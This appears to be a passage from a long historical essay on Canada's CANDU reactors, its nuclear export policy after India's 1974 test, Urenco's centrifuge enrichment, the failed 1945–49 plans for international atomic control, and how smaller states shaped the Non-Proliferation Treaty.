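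Heavy water is the other main cost. Atomic Insights' *Pressurized Heavy Water* estimates that it makes up about 20% of the price of a plant, and that the whole plant costs 10% to 20% more than a comparable light-water one. At Darlington, Ontario's last big CANDU station, the heavy water cost $1.5 billion, or 11% of a total that included a lot of interest. Cheap fuel offsets much of this over a reactor's life. Canada paid more at the start for smaller and more predictable bills later, which suited a public utility that could borrow cheaply.

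### From the prototype to Pickering

The Nuclear Power Demonstration (NPD) reactor in Rolphton, Ontario, began supplying electricity in 1962, though it produced only about 20 megawatts. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state company that ran Chalk River, developed it with Canadian General Electric and the province's public utility, later called Ontario Hydro.

In February 1960, before it had the results, AECL began building a reactor ten times larger at Douglas Point, on Lake Huron. The plant entered service in 1968 but was unreliable, and over its lifetime it generated only 56% of what it could have produced by running constantly at full power. But the engineers learned from it, and the next station, Pickering, near Toronto, was a commercial success. Its first four units, of 515 megawatts each, began entering service in 1971. Ontario Hydro later added four more units there and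 built eight at Bruce and four at Darlington. Quebec and New Brunswick built one each.

AECL also sold twelve reactors abroad: four to South Korea, two each to India, Romania and China, and one each to Pakistan and Argentina. The lack of a large pressure vessel helped, because buyers with little heavy industry could make many of the parts themselves. Few customers stayed with the design, though. South Korea based its later reactors on an American light-water model. Romania signed a licence in 1977 that set fees for as many as sixteen reactors, but its first started only in 1996 and its second in 2007.

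### India's test and Canada's export rules

If countries can use a technology without the leader's permission, they may not need its inventor's permission either. Canada learned this from CIRUS, a research reactor it agreed in 1956 to give India as foreign aid. CIRUS was a 40-megawatt reactor related to NRX, the large research reactor at Chalk River, and was not a CANDU. The United States supplied its heavy water. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspections, which barely existed at the time.

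By 1971 Canadian officials suspected that India might use the plutonium in an explosive. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India did so, and she declined to discuss what she called a hypothetical case. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promise. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation four days later and ended it permanently in 1976.

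The cut-off did not stop India's power programme. Canada had been helping to build two CANDUs in Rajasthan and had agreed to transfer the technology. Indian engineers finished the second without Canada and went on to develop 18 working reactors from the design. India's American light-water reactors at Tarapur were more vulnerable. When the United States stopped sending enriched fuel after a 1978 law, India had to find another supplier, and France took over in 1982. The contrast is some of the best evidence that natural-uranium reactors give a country autonomy, which in India's case meant autonomy from Canada.

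Canada tightened its export terms twice. In December 1974 it required safeguards on all the items it supplied, and on any nuclear material made with those items, for as long as they were in use. Buyers had to promise not to make any nuclear explosive, whatever they called it, and to get Canada's consent before extracting plutonium from the fuel. In December 1976 Canada limited new sales to countries that had joined the NPT or accepted equivalent inspections of their whole nuclear programme.

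Canada used its uranium exports to enforce the new terms. At the start of 1977 it stopped shipments to the European Community and Japan, which had not yet accepted the terms. Both agreed to stricter arrangements within about a year, and the shipments resumed. Canada was less successful when buyers had another supplier. In 1979 Argentina turned down a cheaper Canadian offer and ordered a heavy-water reactor from West Germany, which did not insist on inspecting Argentina's other facilities.

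A supplier acting alone could therefore lose sales without preventing anything, so exporters needed common rules. In 1975 the United States brought the main exporters together in London, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The seven founding members were Canada, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan. In 1978 the group published guidelines listing the exports that should require safeguards. Members made inspection of a buyer's whole nuclear programme a general condition of supply only in 1992, sixteen years after Canada had.

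Canada had a place in the group because it exported reactors and uranium. It is harder to show that Canada caused the later rule, because American law had required much the same since 1978 and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 changed many governments' minds. The United States was also able to get the rule relaxed in 2008, when it persuaded the group to exempt India. Canada accepted the exemption and signed a new nuclear agreement with India two years later.

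### Orders and refurbishments in 2025–2026

Twenty-six CANDU reactors are still running, 17 of them in Canada. Together they have about 18 gigawatts of capacity, a little under 5% of the world's nuclear capacity, or about 6% with India's derivatives included. Edwards (2026), in *CANDU's nuclear reactor business is unsupportable without overseas sales*, counts no new Canadian orders since 1979 and only six foreign ones. Edwards is a long-standing critic of nuclear power, but the industry does not dispute that orders have been rare.

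Most recent work has gone into extending the lives of existing reactors. Ontario finished refurbishing Darlington's four units early in 2026. The last was four months early and $150 million under budget, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Government of Canada launches Nuclear Energy Strategy* (2026). Earlier refurbishments at Bruce and in New Brunswick had gone well over budget. In September the province's power company signed a $1.7 billion contract to refurbish Pickering's Unit 5, which should keep the reactor running into the 2060s, according to The Canadian Press' *Candu Energy-Aecon JV signs $1.7B contract for Pickering Unit 5 refurbishment* (2026).

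Prospects for new reactors are less certain. Romania plans two more CANDUs beside its existing pair. Two other possible projects, in Turkey and the United States, have not yet been ordered. In November AtkinsRéalis, the Canadian engineering company that holds the licence for the design, agreed to study a plant of up to six units in Turkey. It expects Turkey to provide more than half of the investment, according to World Nuclear News' *AtkinsRéalis producing study for six-unit Candu plant in Turkey* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Indiana considering 6 GW Candu nuclear project* (2026) reports that up to eight units are being considered in the United States, where the company told the regulator in June that it intended to seek a licence.

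The Canadian government wants up to ten large new reactors at home, but the provinces choose the designs. *Make decisions about Canada's nuclear buildout in daylight* (Frank, 2026) compares the two main candidates. The new CANDU, the Monark, would use Canadian suppliers and natural uranium, but its developer, AtkinsRéalis, does not expect to finish the design until about 2030. Six units of the rival AP1000 already run in the United States and China. The AP1000 comes from Westinghouse, an American company that two Canadian firms bought in 2023, and it needs enriched fuel from American or European plants. The US government is seeking a 20% stake in Westinghouse.

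Ontario has already chosen a foreign design for its first new reactor in decades. The BWRX-300, a small reactor under construction at Darlington, comes from the American-Japanese company GE Vernova Hitachi and runs on enriched fuel. World Nuclear News' *Canada aims to grow nuclear and uranium capacity, at home and abroad* (2026) reports that the government plans to meet its "modest need" for enriched fuel mainly through contracts with allies, and has not decided whether Canada should ever enrich its own uranium. Canada avoided enriched fuel in its power stations for more than sixty years, but it evidently now considers the risk of importing some acceptable.

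### How independent CANDU was

*Stalking Horses*, a history of Britain's early civil nuclear programme, distinguishes dependence on another state's resources from sensitivity, which is how hard those resources would be to replace if that state withheld them. The distinction is useful for judging CANDU because Canada depended on the United States for heavy water well into the 1960s. In Canada's first attempt to produce heavy water on a large scale, seawater corroded the plant at Glace Bay, Nova Scotia, before it could produce anything, and AECL had to rebuild it.

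Canada at first depended on American heavy water but was not very sensitive to a cut-off. An operator fills a CANDU reactor with heavy water once and then replaces small losses, whereas a light-water reactor needs new enriched fuel every year or two. By withholding heavy water, the United States could have delayed the next Canadian reactor, but it could not have quickly shut down those already running. Large Canadian heavy-water plants made the country self-sufficient later in the 1970s.

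That independence has since weakened. Natural Resources Canada's *Nuclear Energy Strategy* (2026) acknowledges that the last Canadian heavy-water plants closed in the 1990s and that a new series of CANDUs would need a new source of heavy water. The government still owns the design and promises to preserve the ability to build and run reactors without foreign help. Maintaining that ability between orders is expensive, and a private company would probably have given up the design long ago. The state paid for most of CANDU's development, and in 2011 it sold AECL's reactor business for only $15 million, plus a share of future income. It also plans to spend $2.2 billion over ten years to renew Chalk River.

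Whether the subsidy was worth it depends partly on how Canada would have fared with light-water reactors. The United States supplied most of its allies reliably, so Canada might have paid for protection it didn't need. But relying on US enrichment carried a real risk. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new enrichment contracts because it had sold all its planned capacity, and the 1978 law required the United States to renegotiate agreements with existing customers. Neither change threatened Ontario's reactors.

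CANDU had much less effect on other countries' choices. It gave India and a few other buyers an alternative to American fuel, but most countries still chose light-water reactors, and there is little sign that it changed American policy. Canada influenced export rules because it sold uranium and reactors that other countries wanted, not because it could do without the United States.

### Urenco's different route

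Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands responded to the same American near-monopoly by enriching uranium themselves. In 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop the gas centrifuge together, and a year later they founded a jointly owned company, Urenco. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute, so that the heavier molecules move towards the wall. It uses about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a fiftieth of what the older American plants needed. One European machine produces between 40 and 100 SWU a year. A large reactor needs about 140,000, so supplying one takes between 1,400 and 3,500 machines. The partners could start with a small plant and add machines as they found customers.

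Canada did not have this option when it designed NPD, because nobody had yet made centrifuges work commercially. Urenco was also only one of several suppliers that broke the near-monopoly. The Soviet Union began selling enrichment to Western Europe in the 1970s, and France built a large plant with Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran as partners.

Urenco also lost control of its technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for one of its Dutch subcontractors, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan used them to make material for nuclear weapons, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The theft arguably did more damage than CIRUS, the reactor Canada had supplied willingly.

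Urenco has nevertheless gained more influence in the market than CANDU. It reports a capacity of 17.2 million SWU a year at the end of 2025, more than a quarter of the world total that the World Nuclear Association had projected for that year. Part of that capacity is at a plant Urenco opened in New Mexico in 2010. When the last of the old American enrichment plants closed in 2013, this European company became the only large producer in the United States. American utilities now need enrichment from a company that secondary powers partly own, and Urenco's owners keep the centrifuge technology to themselves. But because the plant is in the United States and subject to its regulation, the owners could more easily withhold new investment than fuel in a dispute.

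## Smaller partners and the first plans for international atomic control, 1945–1949

In the autumn of 1945 only the United States had the bomb, and there were no international rules on atomic energy. A secondary power's best chance of shaping the rules for a new technology may come at this stage, before the strongest states have settled their positions. Britain and Canada both tried to shape them, and joined the United States in the first international statement on atomic control. Canada then sat on the United Nations commission that spent more than two years trying to turn the statement into a treaty. The commission failed, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

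### The Washington Declaration

Attlee pressed for the talks that produced the statement. Within weeks of taking office he wrote to Truman that atomic bombs required "a new valuation of what are called national interests", and Brown credits him with bringing about the November meeting in Washington. The Americans had prepared little for it. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record that on 23 October the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, said Truman had expressed no views on what the talks should cover.

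American officials had begun thinking about international control during the war. A history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, describes a proposal by Bush and Conant, who thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. They suggested a free exchange of scientific information, supervised by an international organisation with access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military site. The proposal never reached Roosevelt. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) recommended approaching the Soviet Union directly instead. Stimson doubted that Moscow would take seriously a proposal from a group that included many small nations.

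Attlee wanted to work through the United Nations. *Sharing the Secret*, a newspaper report from 13 November, describes him as arguing that control by the Security Council was necessary for Soviet cooperation. King gave at least tacit approval, and Attlee reportedly dismissed Truman's hope that countries could simply outlaw the bomb. The report relied on British sources who wanted Attlee's position known, so it may exaggerate the disagreement.

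Bush, Sir John Anderson and Lester Pearson seem to have done most of the drafting, but it is hard to tell which government contributed which clause. The central role of the United Nations fits Attlee's argument. The staged approach, starting with scientific exchange, resembles a plan Bush had given Byrnes before the talks.

Truman read the declaration to reporters on 15 November, with Attlee and King beside him. In the text published by the Truman Library (1945), the three leaders offered to exchange basic science with any country that would do the same. They would share the details of industrial uses only after someone had devised "effective enforceable safeguards" . They proposed a United Nations commission to work on four subjects:

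- the exchange of basic scientific information
- controls to keep atomic energy peaceful
- the removal of atomic weapons, and other weapons of mass destruction, from national arsenals
- inspections and other safeguards to protect countries that kept the rules.

The leaders admitted that no safeguards could guarantee security against a nation bent on aggression. Carnegie Endowment's *Nonproliferation Turns 60* (2005) treats the declaration as the first of many efforts to control the bomb and says it contains the principle that safeguards must come before sharing. King told the Canadian House of Commons the following month that control would require "some surrender of national sovereignty", as TIME reported.

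Britain most clearly influenced the timing of the statement, and probably influenced the choice of the United Nations. Requiring safeguards before sharing information also suited the United States, which had the most to withhold.

### Canada's seat on the commission

At a foreign ministers' meeting in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet Union agreed to a commission on condition that it answer to the Security Council on security matters. The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946. The United Nations record lists the five permanent members of the Security Council and Canada as sponsors of the resolution.

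Canada also got a standing seat. The commission consisted of the eleven members of the Security Council, plus Canada whenever it was not on the Council, so other smaller states served only while they had Council seats. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission presents Canada's seat as recognition of its wartime work. The seat was valuable because states outside the commission found it hard even to follow the subject. In the United Nations' *Hundred and Forty-Eighth Meeting* (1948), the Swedish delegate said his country could not judge every aspect of the question because it had not been a member of the commission.

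General Andrew McNaughton, an engineer who had commanded the Canadian army in Britain during the war, represented Canada.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

While the United Nations was setting up the commission, Byrnes asked Dean Acheson to lead a committee on American policy. David Lilienthal, head of a large public power agency, chaired the committee's board of consultants. The board's most influential member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos. The government published their work in March 1946 as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*.

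The consultants did not think inspection alone would work. If countries ran their own enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, inspectors would have to prove that someone was secretly diverting material from an otherwise legal plant. The consultants therefore wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and to own the plants that could make material for bombs. Any such plant owned by a country would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

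The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory. A seizure would also warn the others while there was still time to respond. Countries could continue with research and less dangerous reactors. Acheson's committee liked this division and thought a mere promise to outlaw the bomb offered little hope of security.

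### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier with many friends in Congress, to present the plan. Baruch added two demands before he took it to the commission on 14 June 1946. The treaty had to specify penalties for violations, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal five days later.

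| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal of June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | International control, introduced in stages | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| Existing American bombs | The United States gives them up once the control system is working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | Owned or managed by an international authority | Left in national hands |
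| Punishment of violators | No veto | The Security Council decides, with the veto |

The order of the steps mattered at least as much as the argument over the veto, which attracted the most attention. Each government wanted the other to take the greater risk first. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed the world's only atomic arsenal before anyone could check whether other countries were building one. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs.

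Gromyko rejected the Baruch Plan on 24 July. *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (nuremberg.media, 2021) points out that the United States could expect a majority on the proposed authority. On 25 July, the United States carried out another atomic test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

### Canadian mediation and the vote of December 1946

The Canadians had easy access to the American delegation. The document list in the State Department's *United States policy at the United Nations with respect to the regulation* shows an informal meeting of American, French, Canadian and Australian delegates on the day Gromyko rejected the plan, and two more between the Americans and Canadians in August.

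When political negotiations stalled, the commission turned to technical questions. A committee of scientists under the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers examined each step from the mine to finished bomb material. In September it found no scientific reason why control should be impossible, and the Soviet member agreed. This finding was probably the smaller states' most useful achievement on the commission, but it could not settle who would exercise control.

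In December Baruch demanded a vote before the end of the year, when three of the smaller members would leave. McNaughton tried to soften the confrontation. He seems to have persuaded the commission to approve the principles of Baruch's resolution first and then revise the wording to match a disarmament resolution that the General Assembly had just passed. Several delegations looked for a way to rule out the veto without using the word. The final report stated that the great powers' unanimity rule would have no bearing on the control agency's work.

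These changes did not affect the substance. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), a New York Herald Tribune report, described the political recommendations as only slightly different from Baruch's. Gromyko said he objected to the proposal itself as well as its wording. He accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but would not give up the veto over punishment.

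A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) shows that there were major disagreements beyond the veto over punishments, which Kihss called the only one. Gromyko also complained that the report did not place the control system under the Security Council, and he still wanted the ban on weapons to come first.

On 30 December the delegates made their last attempts at compromise. The Dutch suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, to show how much the members agreed on the rest, but dropped the idea. Australia suggested that the two opponents abstain and list the passages they disliked. The commission then adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. McNaughton voted for it, saying that the veto clauses represented the greatest possible measure of agreement.

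The abstentions avoided an open break but did not bring a treaty any closer. The Security Council took up the report in February 1947, with a Canadian representative present although Canada was not a member (UN Security Council, 1947). That August the American diplomat George Kennan judged the negotiations worthless, and officials in Washington went back to bargaining with Britain and Canada over uranium.

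The commission produced two more reports before announcing in May 1948 that it had reached an impasse. In June the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the reports, but in November the General Assembly backed the majority's plan. *This is Canada* (1949), a publication promoting the country, says that McNaughton played an important part in all three reports.

By then McNaughton was defending the plan more than mediating. In the Assembly's 1948 debate, India's delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, refused to accept international ownership of uranium while oil stayed in private hands. She thought full inspection and control of production would be enough. McNaughton and a British minister answered the objections to international ownership. Canada therefore did not speak for other countries without the bomb, which had their own reasons to resist the plan.

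### Why the plan failed

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists several of scholars' explanations, including Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty.

The simplest explanation is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb. He had ordered a full-scale programme in August 1945, before anyone offered him a plan for international control, and spies such as Fuchs were helping it. Any serious system of control would have required a closed country to admit foreign inspectors. In 1948 the Soviet delegation made a limited concession by offering to let the ban and the controls take effect at the same time. But the Soviet Union was then less than a year from its first test, so the offer may have been meant mainly for the public.

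Stalin had good reasons to refuse the American terms. Under the December 1946 report, the commission would decide when each stage was complete, and the United States could usually count on a majority there. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits early, while the Americans kept their bombs until the end. Hatz cites one scholar who concluded that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

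The problem with the stages went back to the Washington Declaration, which Britain and Canada had signed with the United States. It made a survey of raw materials the second stage and gave no date for removing weapons. A day later, the three leaders signed their private memorandum on atomic cooperation. Moscow probably knew of the memorandum, since Donald Maclean handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington.

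Domestic politics made the American position harder to change. The Canadian spy scandal became public four months before Baruch's speech, and Congress passed the McMahon Act during the negotiations. Truman would have struggled to win the Senate's consent to a treaty that gave up the bomb sooner or left violators with a veto. These pressures explain why the United States offered so little, but Stalin might have rejected a more generous offer too.

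Soviet determination is the strongest of these explanations because it would probably have defeated even a fairer plan, though the American terms meant that no such plan was tested.

### What Britain and Canada could have done

Britain had helped to close off an earlier opportunity. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had proposed openness to avoid an arms race, but Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea at Hyde Park. Roosevelt had been sympathetic until Churchill talked him out of it. An approach in 1944 might have seemed less threatening to Moscow, but it is doubtful that Stalin would have given up his own bomb in return.

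The Washington talks offered a more practical chance. Bush and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, tentatively suggested that the United States keep making bomb material but store it as metal bars instead of assembling it into weapons. International inspectors could check the bars later. They thought this would show goodwill and cause only some delay if the country needed bombs. Groves did not make concessions easily, so the Americans might have listened to a similar proposal from Attlee and King.

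The declaration contained nothing like this offer, which would have answered part of the later Soviet complaint, although the Americans could have assembled the bars into bombs again.

Britain could also have refused to support Baruch's position on the veto. In November 1945 Attlee had reportedly favoured control by the Security Council, which was closer to what Gromyko wanted than to Baruch's plan. But *Dissenting Visions* (Roitto, 2015) traces a shift in British policy within about a year, from open internationalism to secret realism. *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* (1946), published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), shows Attlee briefing Commonwealth leaders in May 1946 on Britain's atomic work and the plans for international control. He asked them to keep the discussion secret because of his delicate negotiations with Washington and Ottawa. Britain was unlikely to oppose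 the Americans in public while it hoped to get information from them.

A British or Canadian refusal might have forced Baruch to delay the vote or accept a narrower report. But it probably could not have produced a treaty, because that required both the Soviet Union and the US Senate to agree.

### What survived

Diplomats stopped pursuing international ownership of dangerous plants as a practical goal, but the less ambitious parts of the plan lasted longer. The commission had worked out where in the process inspectors would need to account for uranium and plutonium. The international agency founded in 1957 also relied on accounting and inspection, though it left the plants under national control. The declaration's principle that a country should accept safeguards in return for civil technology also survived.

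Canada applied some of these ideas at home. It passed its own atomic control law in 1946, and McNaughton became the first president of the board that enforced it.

Canada also kept its place in the negotiations. *Pearson and Canada's Role in Nuclear Disarmament and Arms Control Negotiations, 1945-1957* (Levitt, 1993) traces its participation into a second UN commission, where the United States and the Soviet Union were again the main negotiators. Canada's early involvement had given it a lasting seat and some influence over wording, but Canada had nothing that either superpower needed badly enough to accept, in return, a risk it had already refused.

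## The view that middle powers can write lasting rules: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1958 there was no prospect of the nuclear powers giving up their weapons, so Ireland proposed a more modest agreement to stop other countries from getting them. Ten years later the proposal had become the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has 191 members. On one view, the treaty shows that middle powers can write lasting rules. Ireland suggested the basic bargain, Mexico and Sweden drafted parts of the text, and West Germany, Italy and Japan won changes by withholding their support. But the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the central prohibitions themselves and had their own reasons for wanting them.

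### Ireland's campaign at the United Nations

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, began his campaign with a speech to the General Assembly in September 1958. A month later he proposed that, during a pause in nuclear testing, the nuclear powers should not supply nuclear weapons to other countries, and those countries should not make them. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* credits him with seeing that the superpowers had the power to arrange such a deal and a shared interest in it.

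The United States was planning to reassure its NATO allies after Sputnik by sharing nuclear weapons with them, and Aiken's proposal threatened those plans. He withdrew his draft and asked for a vote on one paragraph, a warning that more nuclear powers would endanger peace and make disarmament harder. It passed by 37 votes to none, but 44 countries abstained, including the Western allies. In Dublin, opposition politicians complained that "a tiny country" should leave such matters to the great powers.

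Aiken raised the issue again every year. The Assembly passed Irish resolutions in 1959 and 1960, but the 1960 resolution called only for temporary, voluntary restraint. The Kennedy administration, which took office in 1961, was more willing to override its allies' doubts, and that autumn Ireland asked for a permanent international agreement.

In *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the Irish delegate Ronan (1961) explained to Dublin how his team won over both sides. They showed drafts in advance to the Americans, British, French, Canadians, Japanese, Poles and Soviets. They moved a reference to inspection into the preamble to satisfy Moscow. They asked the nuclear powers to keep control of their weapons, which satisfied NATO because it left the United States free to station its own in allied countries. France would have abstained in a vote, so the Irish arranged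 for the Peruvian delegate to suggest not holding one. The Assembly adopted the resolution by acclamation on 4 December 1961.

At the same session, Sweden proposed that the United Nations ask countries without nuclear weapons whether they would promise not to make them or host anyone else's. The Assembly passed the resolution, but the United States and several of its allies voted against it in committee. Ireland got unanimous support for its own resolution by leaving out hosting, on which the United States would not give way. Ireland helped to set the agenda, but it did not change where the United States kept its weapons.

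### The founding of the IAEA

Smaller states had already helped design the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would carry out inspections. Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. The United States first negotiated its statute with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal, most of which had uranium at home or in their colonies. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the talks in 1956. India led the resistance to strict controls, and the final text weakened the agency's power over plutonium that countries extracted from their fuel.

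The statute reserved seats on the governing board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, which initially included Canada. It also set aside two seats for Belgium, Portugal, Poland and Czechoslovakia to share as uranium producers. This was a real improvement for Belgium, which had no seat on the wartime committees. But when the agency opened in 1957, it could inspect only what a country or its supplier chose to put under safeguards.

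### Why threshold states had bargaining power

VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2019), from a research centre in Vienna, lists the countries that seemed able to build a bomb within ten years of China's first test in 1964, including West Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada, Australia, Sweden, Switzerland and India. A treaty without them would have achieved little, so the superpowers needed their signatures.

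Sweden had gone further than most towards a bomb. Its defence research institute began studying atomic weapons in 1945, and its civil programme, based on heavy water and Swedish uranium, could also have supplied plutonium for bombs. In the 1950s the head of the armed forces asked for the weapon. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander put off the decision. From 1958 scientists could study how to protect the country from nuclear attack, which in practice included much work on weapon design, but they could not build anything. By the mid-1960s the armed forces were losing interest because a bomb would have taken money from their aircraft and ships. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968.

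Sweden had therefore more or less abandoned its programme before it proposed its main changes to the treaty, so a threat to restart the programme would not have been very credible. Sweden's past work still made its signature valuable, as an example to other neutral countries and as a sign that a capable state could accept the terms.

West Germany was in a stronger position. In 1954 it had promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but it had made no such promise to the Soviet Union. The Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, privately thought West Germany had to join before the nuclear powers completed ratification, according to a once-confidential history of the negotiations (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 2025).

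The superpowers agreed the wording of Articles I and II in December 1966. Under this basic bargain, nuclear powers may not hand over nuclear weapons or help others to make them, and other members may not make or receive them. The United States had not shown the wording to its allies, and the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, was so angry that he publicly attacked William Foster, the American negotiator. After several months of talks, the United States gave its allies written interpretations. Under these, the treaty would not stop the United States from keeping American warheads in allied countries or planning nuclear defence with them, and a future European federation could inherit the weapons of a member state. Foster gave the interpretations to his Soviet counterpart, Roshchin, who neither accepted nor challenged them. Western European governments were still defending nuclear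 sharing as compatible with the treaty in 2026. The point that West Germany secured has therefore lasted, although it was more a loosening of a rule than a new rule.

### Safeguards: Article III

The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, chaired jointly by the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated the treaty in detail in Geneva. Eight of its members belonged to neither superpower's alliance: Brazil, Burma, Egypt (then called the United Arab Republic), Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. In August 1967 the co-chairmen presented identical drafts that left the article on safeguards blank.

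They had left the blank mainly because of Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation, which already inspected its six members. The Soviet Union dismissed this as allies inspecting each other and wanted the IAEA to do it. West Germany and Italy feared that foreign inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also complained that France, which already had the bomb and did not intend to sign, would escape inspection and gain a commercial advantage.

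In March 1967 the Americans suggested giving the IAEA and Euratom three years to agree on how the IAEA would check Euratom's system. If they failed, the IAEA would apply its own safeguards. The Euratom countries rejected that condition, and the United States dropped it. Roshchin then rejected the softer version. In September he offered a compromise that let countries negotiate with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", so that Euratom could bargain for its members. A longer history from the U.S. State Department (2018) shows that Foster had given him a practical reason to compromise. Euratom legally owned all the civil nuclear material in its member countries, so the IAEA could hardly inspect it without Euratom's agreement.

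West Germany was still dissatisfied, and the treaty almost failed that October. Some American officials suggested making safeguards voluntary to save relations with West Germany and Italy. Instead, the United States offered a revised text that fitted five principles agreed by the Euratom countries, and the Soviet Union accepted it in January 1968. The final article applies safeguards to nuclear material, although the Soviet Union had wanted them to cover whole facilities as well. The IAEA may also use Euratom's records to avoid repeating Euratom's work.

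The best evidence for the view is that West Germany and its partners made the United States change its draft, and that the Soviet Union accepted a role for Euratom that it had firmly refused. They did not get everything, since West Germany had wanted the IAEA to do little more than check Euratom's paperwork.

Smaller states had less success when they asked the nuclear powers to accept the same inspections. Canada and others called the inspection article discriminatory, but Canada dropped its objection because it expected the United States and Britain to offer to open their civil plants to the IAEA. They made the offer in December 1967. The Soviet Union refused to do the same, and the co-chairmen set aside a Swedish amendment that would have gradually made such inspections compulsory for all the nuclear powers.

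### Peaceful use and regional zones: Articles IV and VII

Countries without nuclear weapons worried that the treaty would hold back their nuclear industries. Article IV therefore affirms an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, wanted to add that the nuclear powers had a duty to share their technology. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) shows that both superpowers rejected the word "duty". They agreed instead that members able to help would cooperate in doing so. Latin American countries won further changes when the treaty reached the General Assembly in 1968. García Robles described these changes to his government in *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (1968).

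Threshold states also gained because the Americans interpreted the ban on making weapons narrowly. American officials told Australia, which wanted to stay as close to building a bomb as India or Japan could, that it could enrich uranium and stockpile bomb material as long as both were under safeguards. The treaty's promise of technology proved less reliable, as suppliers restricted exports of the most sensitive equipment, especially after India's 1974 test. Iran and other members have argued that Article IV gives them a right to enrich uranium, but its wording is too general to settle the dispute.

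Mexico also proposed Article VII, which confirms that countries may set up regional zones free of nuclear weapons. The superpowers accepted it easily because they had no wish to forbid such zones. A third Mexican idea, that nuclear powers should provide nuclear explosions for civil engineering at low cost, became Article V. That article has had almost no practical effect, which shows that getting a clause into a treaty does not ensure that it will be used.

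### Disarmament: Article VI

American officials knew that other countries feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". On 22 September 1967 the acting head of the US disarmament agency, who did not yet know of Mexico's new proposal, advised that a binding article on disarmament would be "non-negotiable" and that the subject belonged in the preamble. Two months later the State Department approved such an article. Smaller states had thus changed American policy, but the superpowers removed much of what Mexico had asked for.

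| | Mexican draft, September 1967 | Superpowers' draft, January 1968 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must negotiate | Nuclear-weapon states | All members | All members |
| How soon | "with all speed and perseverance" | No mention | The arms race should end "at an early date" |
| About what | A test ban, an end to weapons production and the elimination of stockpiles | The nuclear arms race and disarmament | The nuclear arms race and nuclear disarmament |

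The American delegation objected to "all speed" because other members could later use it to accuse the nuclear powers of breaking their word. Roshchin was less worried and told the Americans that the two countries would be negotiating for many years anyway, so it would do no harm to say so in the treaty. Alva Myrdal, the Swedish delegate, complained in February 1968 that the new wording was much weaker than Mexico's. She got the words "nuclear" and "at an early date" added to the article and a reference to a complete test ban added to the preamble. The State Department thought her requests moderate and accepted them to attract non-aligned votes.

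Mexico was not a threshold state and had already given up nuclear weapons under a Latin American treaty. It had influence because the superpowers needed a large majority in the General Assembly. The superpowers also saw Mexico as helpful, whereas Brazil and India were asking for changes to the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The 25-year term

Both superpowers originally wanted a permanent treaty. Italy and Japan suggested letting members leave if there was no progress on disarmament within five years, and the Americans replied that the Soviet Union would never agree. Italy then proposed a time limit, and West Germany and Japan also opposed a permanent commitment. The superpowers eventually accepted a conference after 25 years at which a majority of members would decide how long to extend the treaty.

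The Soviet Union at first saw no need for reviews of the treaty. It then agreed to one review five years into the treaty, and later to a Swedish proposal for one every five years if a majority asked. The smaller states also defeated a proposed Soviet rule that would have let a majority impose amendments on the rest, though every nuclear power kept a veto over them.

Sweden, West Germany, Japan, Switzerland and Australia had all joined by 1977. India never did.

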